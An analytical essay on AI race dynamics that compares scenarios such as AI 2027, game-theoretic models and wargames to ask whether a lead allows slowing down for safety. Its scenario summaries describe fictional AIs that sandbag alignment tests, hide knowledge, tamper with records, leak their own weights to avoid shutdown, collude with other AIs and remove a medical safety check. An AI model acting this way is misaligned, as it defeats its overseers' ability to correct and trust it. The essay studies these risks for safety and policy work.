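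The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* comes closest to this prediction, but the merger happens after OpenBrain has given up its lead. In the race ending, government officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain, but there is no such merger, and the company keeps its 20% of the world's computing power.

A merger that starts a few years before takeoff leaves time to build new power plants and data centres, which can raise the whole country's share of computing power, while one that starts mid-takeoff allows only for moving existing chips around. Aschenbrenner's earlier version could therefore produce a much larger lead, but politicians would have to spend vast sums and override private companies before seeing the AI that would justify it.

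### Export controls

Export controls limit a country's supply of new chips but don't remove the chips it already has. In the scenario, China doubles its AI hardware in the year to mid-2026, from the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips to 3 million. Huawei chips make up 53% of the increase, smuggled Nvidia chips 30% and legal imports 17%. If the American government had stopped all the smuggling that year, China would have had 15% less hardware, and its research would have been about 6% slower.

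In the scenario, the White House tightens the controls in August 2027, and the gap between the two countries is then more likely to grow than to shrink. That is true, but the effect would be small at first. By November, China would have 7% less hardware than without the new rules, and its research would be only 3% slower. These figures assume that the rules stop every import, and that without them China's chips would have come from the same mix of sources as before and its hardware would have kept doubling every year.

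Chip controls matter much more if they start years before the takeoff, because they then help determine how many chips China has at the start. A country that wants to protect its lead this way has to impose controls while people still disagree about whether a takeoff is coming.

The same arithmetic applies to an attack on Taiwan, which some Chinese officials in the story recommend because TSMC, the island's leading chipmaker, makes more than 80% of American AI chips. If American hardware also doubled every year, losing all of those chips for three months would slow American research by about 5%. Cutting off the chips would therefore be a poor reason to start a war during a fast takeoff, but a much better one if Chinese leaders expected the race to last for years. They might also have reasons unrelated to chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI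 race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

### Sabotage

Dean measures sabotage by the share of a rival's research multiplier that an attacker prevents. If an AI would have made research 27.8 times as fast and sabotage holds it to 25, the sabotage counts as 10%. Dean uses this example for China's sabotage of OpenBrain in August 2027, but the table in the same forecast lists 3% for China that month and 10% for OpenBrain's sabotage of DeepCent.

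| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's advantage in hacking | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 4 times | 50 times |
| Slowdown of DeepCent | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown of OpenBrain | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The first row compares the companies' "hacking horizons". An AI has a horizon of ten hours if it succeeds at half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five people ten hours.

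Early attacks in the forecast are secret, because an undetected bug can disrupt a project for weeks or months. Attackers can also poison training data, and even the possibility slows DeepCent, which has to test the same dataset repeatedly. Later, both sides care less about secrecy. The first serious American attacks, in response to the theft of Agent-2, do little immediate damage. By then, 40% of China's AI hardware is at a fortified site with no outside connections.

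The estimate of 40% depends heavily on a poll of the ten people in Dean's forecasting session. They considered a cyberwar in which each country tries to slow the other's AI projects, and estimated how many times longer the American AI's hacking horizon would have to be than its rival's for sabotage to add at least a month to the American lead within three months. The average answer was 23. Losing one month out of three is a slowdown of a third, so Dean's estimate of 40% for an advantage of 50 times is a reasonable reading of the poll. But the ten people were guessing about AIs far beyond any that existed, and the average gives little indication of how much they disagreed.

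Using these figures in the slowdown ending is harder to justify. American sabotage and the threat of it slow DeepCent there by 25% in December 2027 and by 40% in February 2028. Dean's 40% is for December in the race ending, where OpenBrain's multiplier is 1,000 and DeepCent's is 200. In the slowdown ending, the two companies are about level in December, and their multipliers in February are 200 and 150. Going by Dean's figures, the February difference would make OpenBrain's hacking horizon only about one and a half times as long as DeepCent's. In the table, even larger advantages correspond to slowdowns of 2% or 3%.

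OpenBrain has the chips to run many more hackers, and the 40% includes work that DeepCent gives up to defend itself, so the true figure could be well above 3%. But 40% looks too high for a contest between AIs this similar, and the scenario needs some other advantage to explain it.

Governments also prepare for physical attacks. In August the president asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres, as a last resort. In October, opponents of a slowdown say that OpenBrain could keep its lead only through sabotage, probably including such strikes, or through a last-minute treaty. Neither ending includes a strike.

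The scenario doesn't estimate how much a missile strike would slow DeepCent, but we can make a rough estimate from its figures. In August 2027, China's main site, next to a nuclear power plant, holds 60% of the country's AI computing power and about four-fifths of DeepCent's. If DeepCent lost the site but kept its researchers and model weights, its research would be a little over half as fast. A successful strike would therefore slow DeepCent only slightly more than the cyberattacks of February 2028 do, at a far greater risk of war. This is another reason to doubt the 40%, although the slowdown from a strike would last until DeepCent could rebuild the site.

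### Would rivals let a large lead last?

In *AI 2027*, sabotage mostly helps the leader, because the side with the better AI is also better at hacking. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), which the scenario cites in a note, predicts that sabotage would mostly hurt the leader. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI.

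"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. Its rivals couldn't rely on promises that it would use the AI peacefully, so they would disable the project before it succeeded, by corrupting training runs or, if necessary, by destroying data centres. Knowing this, no country would openly try for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

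If this is right, a large lead would not last long enough to matter. Without better AI than the leader, the follower could still use spies, missiles, or attacks on power lines and chip supplies. Dean's estimate that China slows OpenBrain by only 5% in December 2027 may therefore be too low for a government that believes it is about to lose everything. In the story, the Chinese leader offers large concessions that November in exchange for a pause, and the Americans refuse. The story does not adequately explain why China doesn't respond with a major attack.

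MAIM's supporters and critics disagree about whether the follower would notice in time, and whether it would dare to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 even though they had been watching Chinese AI for years. A government could also mistake harmless activity for a threat. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might see this as a rush to superintelligence and attack.

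Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied to this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt their proposals. They want countries to agree on inspections and other ways to check what a data centre is doing. This is a fair defence of the policy but a weaker one of the prediction, because China won't attack a lead it can't see, and that lead can grow.

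*AI 2027* fits both sides of this dispute at different times. Until August 2027, China has a spy inside OpenBrain and knows the plans for Agent-4. It then loses the spy, and over the next three months the capability gap grows from about three years of human-pace progress to about 24 years. China still knows it is behind but has less information about when its situation becomes hopeless.

Deterrence could fail even if detection works, because rivals may have too little time to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the strategy assumes a stage of AI progress that rivals can both detect and interrupt before superintelligence arrives. David Abecassis, who wrote the paper, doubts that fully automated AI research would work as the trigger for intervention, since it might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply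 that most projections put that interval at months or years, and that governments could agree to act at an earlier stage.

The pace in *AI 2027* is closer to what they expect. In March 2027 OpenBrain automates coding, in September it has an AI better than any human researcher, and in November it has a superintelligent researcher. A government could act within two months if it had already prepared its attacks, but it might well be too late if it first had to discover Agent-4, agree on what it meant and choose a response.

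A government that is sure of the danger may still be afraid to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. An attack might also fail, since companies can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. It is also hard to say which step towards superintelligence should trigger an attack, because progress is gradual, unlike a missile launch.

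Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have warned of a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and no country has tested the limit by taking down the American power grid. They also point out that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the attacker only tries to stop the project. This is a good answer to critics who say deterrence requires the ability to strike back. But the follower can still fear how the leader would respond to an attack, and that fear can restrain the follower more than MAIM restrains the leader.

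*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the difference from nuclear deterrence in a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. A country gains from attacking only if victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 1 and π is 0.5, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold from 102 to 1,002, so the prospect of a more destructive nuclear war makes an attack less attractive. In the paper's AI race, a country that holds back doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, so D drops out of the threshold and a worse possible disaster doesn't make anyone more careful. The formula supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that fear of a catastrophe won't stop a race by itself, but it doesn't show that sabotage would.

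Better security could be destabilizing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Similarly, in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, neither the US nor China can break the cyber deadlock by December 2027, and China considers war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that countries avoid hardening their projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation.

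RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favors the opposite approach, deterring conflict by making the whole American AI industry more resilient so that an attack would gain little. This would let a leader keep its lead, but it could also frighten a rival that sees the protection being built and thinks it has one last chance to attack.

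Sabotage could shorten a lead even if it deterred nobody. Researchers at RAND object that a country might race anyway, since giving up its project would hurt it about as much as losing the project to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the leader to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. This modest effect may matter more to the size of a lead than whether MAIM prevents superintelligence altogether. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper counts theft of model weights as a kind of attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. If theft counts, China's most effective attack on OpenBrain's lead in *AI 2027* is stealing Agent-2 in February, since its cyberattacks later that year slow OpenBrain by no more than 5%.

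### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

American export policy has been less consistent than the scenarios assume. In April 2025 the government stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules, but it allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. Licensing rules followed in January 2026. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, partly to help domestic producers.

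In *AI 2027*, China legally imports about a million weaker chips in the year to mid-2026, with the combined computing power of 250,000 H100s. A million H200s would provide at least four times as much. With those chips, China would have had 25% more hardware than in the scenario, and its research would have been about 9% faster. The US and Chinese governments would both have to approve that many sales, and China's measured share of computing power, about 10%, was still slightly below the scenario's 12%. But the assumption that Washington keeps tightening the controls as AI becomes more powerful now looks too strong.

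The merger of Chinese AI companies also looks too early, since the leading companies were still competing in late 2026. China's government could move quickly, but a merger that takes a year and hasn't begun by December 2026 would not be complete by the summer of 2027.

The American government has worked with several AI companies at once rather than favouring a single leader. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department quietly starts to hire OpenBrain directly in late 2026. The real department acted more than a year earlier, awarding contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. In November 2025, President Trump also launched the Genesis Mission, which combines federal supercomputers and scientific data for use with AI. The White House compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission left the AI companies and their chips in private hands.

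In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in a dispute over limits on the military use of the company's models. The threat came well before any takeoff, which makes the scenario's use of the law more believable. However, the Pentagon wanted access to one company's AI, which is a much smaller demand than closing five companies' projects.

In October 2026 Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and their job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead. According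 to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), Trump had not said what powers the group would have.

A task force that coordinates agencies does not give any company more chips, even if its name sounds like Aschenbrenner's Project. In the week before the announcement, Trump said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. This is closer to what the White House does in the story in early 2027, when it leaves OpenBrain in private hands and adds security requirements to its contract, than to what it does that November, when it merges six companies. Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 or 2028 hasn't passed, and a crisis could change policy within weeks. But if the government waits for a crisis, any merger will probably come too late for the years of construction he was counting on, and will only move existing chips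 around.

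## Using a lead to slow down for safety

A leading project can give up part of its lead to make its AI safer. It can stop building new models while its staff examine the current one, return to an older model they understand better, or move chips from ordinary research to safety research. Each of these lets rivals narrow the gap. For example, a project with a six-month lead that pauses for two months will have a four-month lead if its rivals continue at the same pace.

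### The case for a healthy lead

Aschenbrenner expected that a company might need to pause in the middle of a takeoff, when each AI helps to design a more capable one and people can no longer easily check the results. He gave the example of a six-month delay to get more assurance that the AI is safe. He also suggested using a large fraction of the company's chips for alignment research, the work of giving AIs the goals their developers intend. He thought a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to do these things.

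He defined a healthy lead as about two years, so a six-month pause would use up a quarter of it. He thought a two-month lead left no margin for safety, because the United States would race through the takeoff, fearing that China was doing the same. He had little faith in a treaty, since either side could break it and might win outright with a head start of a few months. He therefore thought one side had to be far enough ahead to slow down on its own.

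A leading company would use up its lead more slowly by moving chips to safety work than by pausing development. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of how research depends on hardware, a company that moved half its computing power to safety would still do its other research at about 76% of the usual pace. If its rival went through each stage as fast as the leader normally would, a two-month lead would last about eight months. That is almost as long as the whole takeoff in *AI 2027*, from the automation of coding in March 2027 to superintelligence in December.

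But in the story, OpenBrain's safety team is short of human time rather than chips, and extra chips can't replace that time. The team has about ten alignment researchers, and people have to read and argue about the results because the researchers can't trust their AIs to tell a real solution from one that only looks good.

Aschenbrenner shows that a project with a two-year lead could slow down, but not that it would. No company had such a lead in 2026. *AI 2027* is more useful here because its leading project has to decide what to do with a two-month lead.

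### The branch point in *AI 2027*

In September 2027, OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to test the newer Agent-4. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been using its abilities to do those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a successor that people can understand. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

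In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid a public outcry, the government sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and closer monitoring.

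In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes, including changing the model's written rules and retraining it a little. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is as misaligned as before and has learned to be more careful. It then designs a successor that serves its own goals.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside experts, which gives it about five times as much alignment expertise. The enlarged team isolates older copies of Agent-4 and asks each the same questions about its research. The copies can't agree on a story, so they contradict each other. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had largely worked out how AI minds function and was hiding this so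 it could control its successor.

OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but its overseers can read its thoughts and would notice a plot. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. For each month OpenBrain uses Safer-1 instead of Agent-4, it loses 50 months of progress at human pace, or about four years.

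DeepCent catches up by December. Meanwhile, hundreds of alignment researchers join OpenBrain. They try many training methods on Safer-1 and read the AI's reasoning to find out which goals each method produced. By January 2028 this work leads to Safer-2, which is aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Safer-3 follows in February with a multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's AI.

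### What decides between the endings

The slowdown sets OpenBrain back about three months, since it only gets back to its October level in January, with Safer-2. The two endings show a similar delay. OpenBrain has a multiplier of 200 in February if it slows down, and 250 in November if it doesn't.

OpenBrain stays level with DeepCent despite delaying for three months with a two-month lead, which should leave it a month behind. This is partly because American cyberattacks, and the precautions against them, slow DeepCent by 25%. At that pace, DeepCent needs 2.7 months instead of two to reach OpenBrain's October level, and gets there around the end of December. If the attacks did less damage than the scenario assumes, the pause would put DeepCent ahead for a while.

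DeepCent is two months behind in both endings, so the size of the lead can't explain why the committee votes differently. Public pressure and the committee's own fears decide the vote, and two members changing their minds would be enough to change the result. The lead does determine whether OpenBrain would still be ahead after a pause. With the six-month lead it had in mid-2026, OpenBrain could have taken the same pause and still been three months ahead.

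The extra chips from the merger of the American projects matter less than one might expect, at least until February. The merger gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's computing power instead of twice as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate implies that a company with twice its rival's hardware would go from level in December to about two weeks ahead by February. That is already more than the roughly eight days implied by the scenario's multipliers. The merger would matter more if the race continued for many more months.

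How many months of lead are enough depends mostly on how hard alignment is. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, an AI that thinks in readable English is still good enough to speed up research 20-fold, and researchers turn it into an aligned one within about two months. If they had needed Aschenbrenner's six months, OpenBrain would have had to let DeepCent go far ahead or go back to an AI it didn't trust. If alignment were much easier, the quick fixes in the race ending might have worked, and the vote on whether to slow down would hardly have mattered.

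The slowdown ending is poor evidence that two months would be enough in reality. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible course. They then went back to the branch point and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. They consider slowing down the better choice but don't recommend the rest of the slowdown ending.

Even there, the pause makes only one of the two AIs safe. DeepCent's staff know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own AI is misaligned too, but they can't slow down without falling further behind, so they need an alignment method that works quickly and doesn't weaken the AI. Hundreds of experts claim to have one, and the Chinese government orders DeepCent to choose among them. DeepCent, which has even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had in August, picks a method that everyone present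 believes in, but it fails.

DeepCent is level or nearly level with OpenBrain when this happens, but it feels unable to pause because it has a fifth of OpenBrain's computing power and expects to fall behind. A project's willingness to slow down may therefore depend less on its current position than on where it expects to be in a few months. OpenBrain might have reduced the danger by giving DeepCent the training method behind Safer-2, if it could do so without helping DeepCent build more capable AIs.

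The race ending raises a different problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. A larger lead makes a pause less risky, but it can also convince the people in charge that racing works. In October, OpenBrain's leaders couldn't slow down because their lead was too small. By November the lead has grown from two months to three, and the capability gap is far larger. China wants a mutual slowdown, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" They see no need to slow down because their lead is growing.

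### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how much safety a leader can choose and still win. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

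Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival has two options:

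- It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it.
- It can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ.

The rival holds back as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

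For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.6. The leader can then choose a safety level of up to 0.5 without being overtaken. At 0.5, the rival gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which would also give it 0.2, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the rival would get 0.28 by holding back and almost 0.4 by overtaking. It would overtake, and the leader's extra caution would have raised the chance of disaster from 50% to 60%.

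Doubling the lead to 0.6 would let the leader be completely safe, and so would halving the enmity to 0.3. In this model, better relations between the rivals can therefore improve safety as much as a larger lead, which is Aschenbrenner's focus. Except at maximum enmity, the leader can also take more precautions than its lead alone would suggest, because the rival fears a disaster too.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Two random capabilities differ by μ/3 on average, so if μ is no larger than *e*, the average safety level is μ/(3*e*) and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(3*e*). The paper's general formula for *n* teams is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). With μ and *e* both at 1, the risk is 67% for two teams and 80% for four, because the top two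 teams are usually closer in capability when more teams compete.

The less expected result is about information. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

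A team that knows nothing about its position in the race gains little by dropping a few precautions, since this slightly improves its chance of winning but certainly makes its AI more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. When both teams know the race is close, each can see that a small cut in safety would decide it, so each team's cuts lead the other to cut further.

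OpenBrain's decision in September 2027 fits this pattern. Its leaders hesitate to pause because they know DeepCent is two months behind, and they might have agreed to a pause if they had believed the lag was still six months. But companies that sell their AIs can't keep the AIs' abilities entirely secret, so the safest column is hardly an option for them. In most real races the choice is between the other two columns, where more openness helps in some cases and hurts in others.

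The model assumes both teams estimate the risk correctly, but in *AI 2027* the committee argues mainly about whether Agent-4 is dangerous. If the committee members believe quick fixes have made the AI safe, they will see no reason to slow down, however large their lead. The model also treats the race as a single choice, whereas OpenBrain has to decide again with each new AI. In April 2028, some of its researchers beg for more time before OpenBrain goes ahead with a superintelligent AI, and the company refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

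### What players do with a lead

Researchers have also studied such decisions through tabletop exercises. The largest published set comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually two teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. A session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

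Each turn represents two years. The teams choose up to two policy actions and divide their research effort among different kinds of AI, without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. Near the end, one or more teams can usually deploy an AI powerful enough to transform society. A dice roll determines whether it is safe, and if any team's AI is unsafe, the story ends badly.

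In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about the dangers and had discussed them in character. If the games were independent tests of human behaviour, about 40 refusals in a row would mean the true rate of delay is probably below 7%.

Only a few games produced a deal to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, and usually at least one team with a strong research programme broke it. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader. The companies often ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw the best chances of success where players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification.

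These results count against the slowdown vote in *AI 2027*, but risks are easier to take in a game. Players have only a few hours, are given victory conditions and don't have families at risk. The 43 games weren't independent, because the same three people ran them, helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. Many players came from circles already interested in AI risk. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, which left players less time to wait.

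China behaved differently in the game than in *AI 2027*. Players acting as the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the American government, and the companies seemed the least responsible. Most players were from Europe or the United States, so this may reflect their idea of China more than China itself. However, DeepCent's carelessness in *AI 2027* comes mainly from its weak position, and an American company in that position might behave the same way.

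The games also complicate Armstrong and colleagues' result that having more information often makes rivals more reckless. In the games, an open military build-up seemed to destabilise the world less than a build-up of hacking power, which teams could hide. This secrecy meant a team could fear that its rival was further ahead than it really was.

The AI Futures Project's exercises follow the timetable of *AI 2027* more closely. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game with about a dozen players. One played the American president, another represented the entire AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Dice decided the AI's values, which required Adler's AI to put its own survival above the good of humanity if the two conflicted. A group can use this design to test how well a plan copes with a misaligned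 AI, but the dice settle in advance whether the AI is misaligned, which OpenBrain's committee has to judge from uncertain evidence.

Two of the project's other games, described by someone who played in both, suggest that it matters a great deal which side wants to slow down. In the first, an unusually competent and worried American government led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the United States. In the second, China was the competent and worried side, while the other players behaved roughly as people expect them to in reality. The American side was ahead and unwilling to compromise, China had nothing to offer it, and the AIs won easily.

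The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal. Two games are weak evidence, but the result fits Aschenbrenner's view that the leader's choice matters most. A follower that slows down alone gives up what influence it has, while a leader with more computing power can offer its rivals a share of the benefits.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as senior American national security officials who must advise the president during a crisis over advanced AI. The exercises can show how officials weigh safety against a lead, but they have no opposing team, so they show less about how a rival would use the time during a slowdown.

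### Companies and the idea of a pause in 2026

In 2026 the leaders of several American AI companies publicly supported slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the American government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it slows down when needed.

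On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

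The legal question matters because the leading companies are so close. If Anthropic had paused for three months in October 2026, when it was level with OpenAI, it would have ended up about three months behind. If all the American companies had paused together, none would have lost ground to the others, and by most measurements their lead over the best Chinese models would have been just long enough to cover the pause. A joint slowdown could give American companies room to slow down for safety that none of them has alone, but agreements of this kind are suspect under antitrust law.

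The companies would also need a way to check that everyone was keeping to the agreement. The size of training runs would be a poor measure, since a limit of 10^26 operations would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Better algorithms could keep raising capabilities under such a limit, so an agreement would have to cover research or require tests of the finished AIs.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan from July 2026, relies on governments instead of the leading project's restraint. It calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would stretch the takeoff from one year to many, perhaps ten. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their safety work.

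In Armstrong and colleagues' model, so much openness does not always reduce the risk. If two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) go from knowing only their own capabilities to knowing each other's as well, the risk stays at 67% when μ is 1 and rises from 33% to 42% when μ is 2. But if the agreement also lowers their enmity to 0.6, the risk falls to 48% when μ is 1 and 27% when μ is 2.

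## Scenarios in which several projects are nearly level

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous because the top two are closer together. Veld agrees that close rivals have more reason to cut corners. But in his four-way race scenario, having several competitors also gives the American government a safer AI to fall back on when the best one turns out to be misaligned. Other writers have imagined futures in which leads stay short or stop mattering.

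### The four-way race

The story opens in early 2027, with OpenBrain one month ahead of NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs and more than six months ahead of DeepCent. China steals Agent-2, as it does in *AI 2027*, and DeepCent turns it into a model called Deep-1. OpenBrain then builds Agent-3, which reasons in "neuralese", a flow of numbers that carries more information than words but that people can't read. NeuroMorph quickly adopts neuralese too. Elaris, which has a reputation for reliability, finds that neuralese makes bad behaviour harder to catch, so it keeps its AI's reasoning in text.

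By May the companies have to decide whether to sell their newest agents. Some executives want to keep the chips for research and take more time to fix the models. Others argue that early sales will bring in money for more chips, and they prevail. The new agents can do much of the work of software engineers and other remote workers, and unemployment jumps. Then a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software in its medication dispensers. The AI removes a safety check to make the program faster, knowing that this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress requires the companies to submit their best models for government testing and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

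NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. Its researchers get better at detecting deception from an AI's internal activity. Elaris builds on this work to train Elara-3, which reasons in neuralese without the bad behaviour that Elaris saw in earlier attempts.

Both companies are nevertheless falling further behind OpenBrain by July. Veld doesn't put a number on the gap, but if OpenBrain's research multiplier rises as it does in *AI 2027*, even a one-month lag in August equals about 20 months of progress at human pace. So the companies that start the year nearly level are far apart by the summer, at least in what their AIs can do.

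In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and secretly works towards its own goals. Its overseers become suspicious. Agent-4 expects them to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two AIs agree to cooperate. In October the evidence against Agent-4 reaches the press, and Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph.

The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 becomes confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and points to suspicious behaviour by Elara-3, so the human experts can't be sure. The president has OpenBrain shut Agent-4 down anyway. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, but it has already learned so much from them that its own model, now called Deep-2, is nearly as capable.

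In early November the United States is behind China for the first time. The president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Elaris now has more than 300,000 automated researchers improving Elara-3 and puts 20% of its computing power into alignment and control.

| 2027 | Who is ahead | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| January–April | OpenBrain, by a month | Agent-2 speeds up its research |
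| July–August | OpenBrain, by a growing margin | Agent-3 reasons in neuralese |
| Early November | DeepCent | The US has shut down Agent-4, and DeepCent has learned from it |
| December | Elaris, narrowly | It has most of OpenBrain's chips |

Copies of Agent-4 have meanwhile spread around the world and offer their services to governments that fear American dominance. The United States threatens trade restrictions against any country that accepts. It also sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for countries that let American inspectors into their data centres. Over a dozen countries, including Russia, Brazil and India, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4. On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response.

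The United States has just regained first place, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 persuades them to bargain, because the AIs behind the threats don't fear retaliation as people do. The three AIs agree to divide space. Deep-2 gets 50% and Agent-4 gets 25%, because Deep-2 has more computing power than Agent-4 and the trust of China's leaders. Elara-3 gets the remaining 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies.

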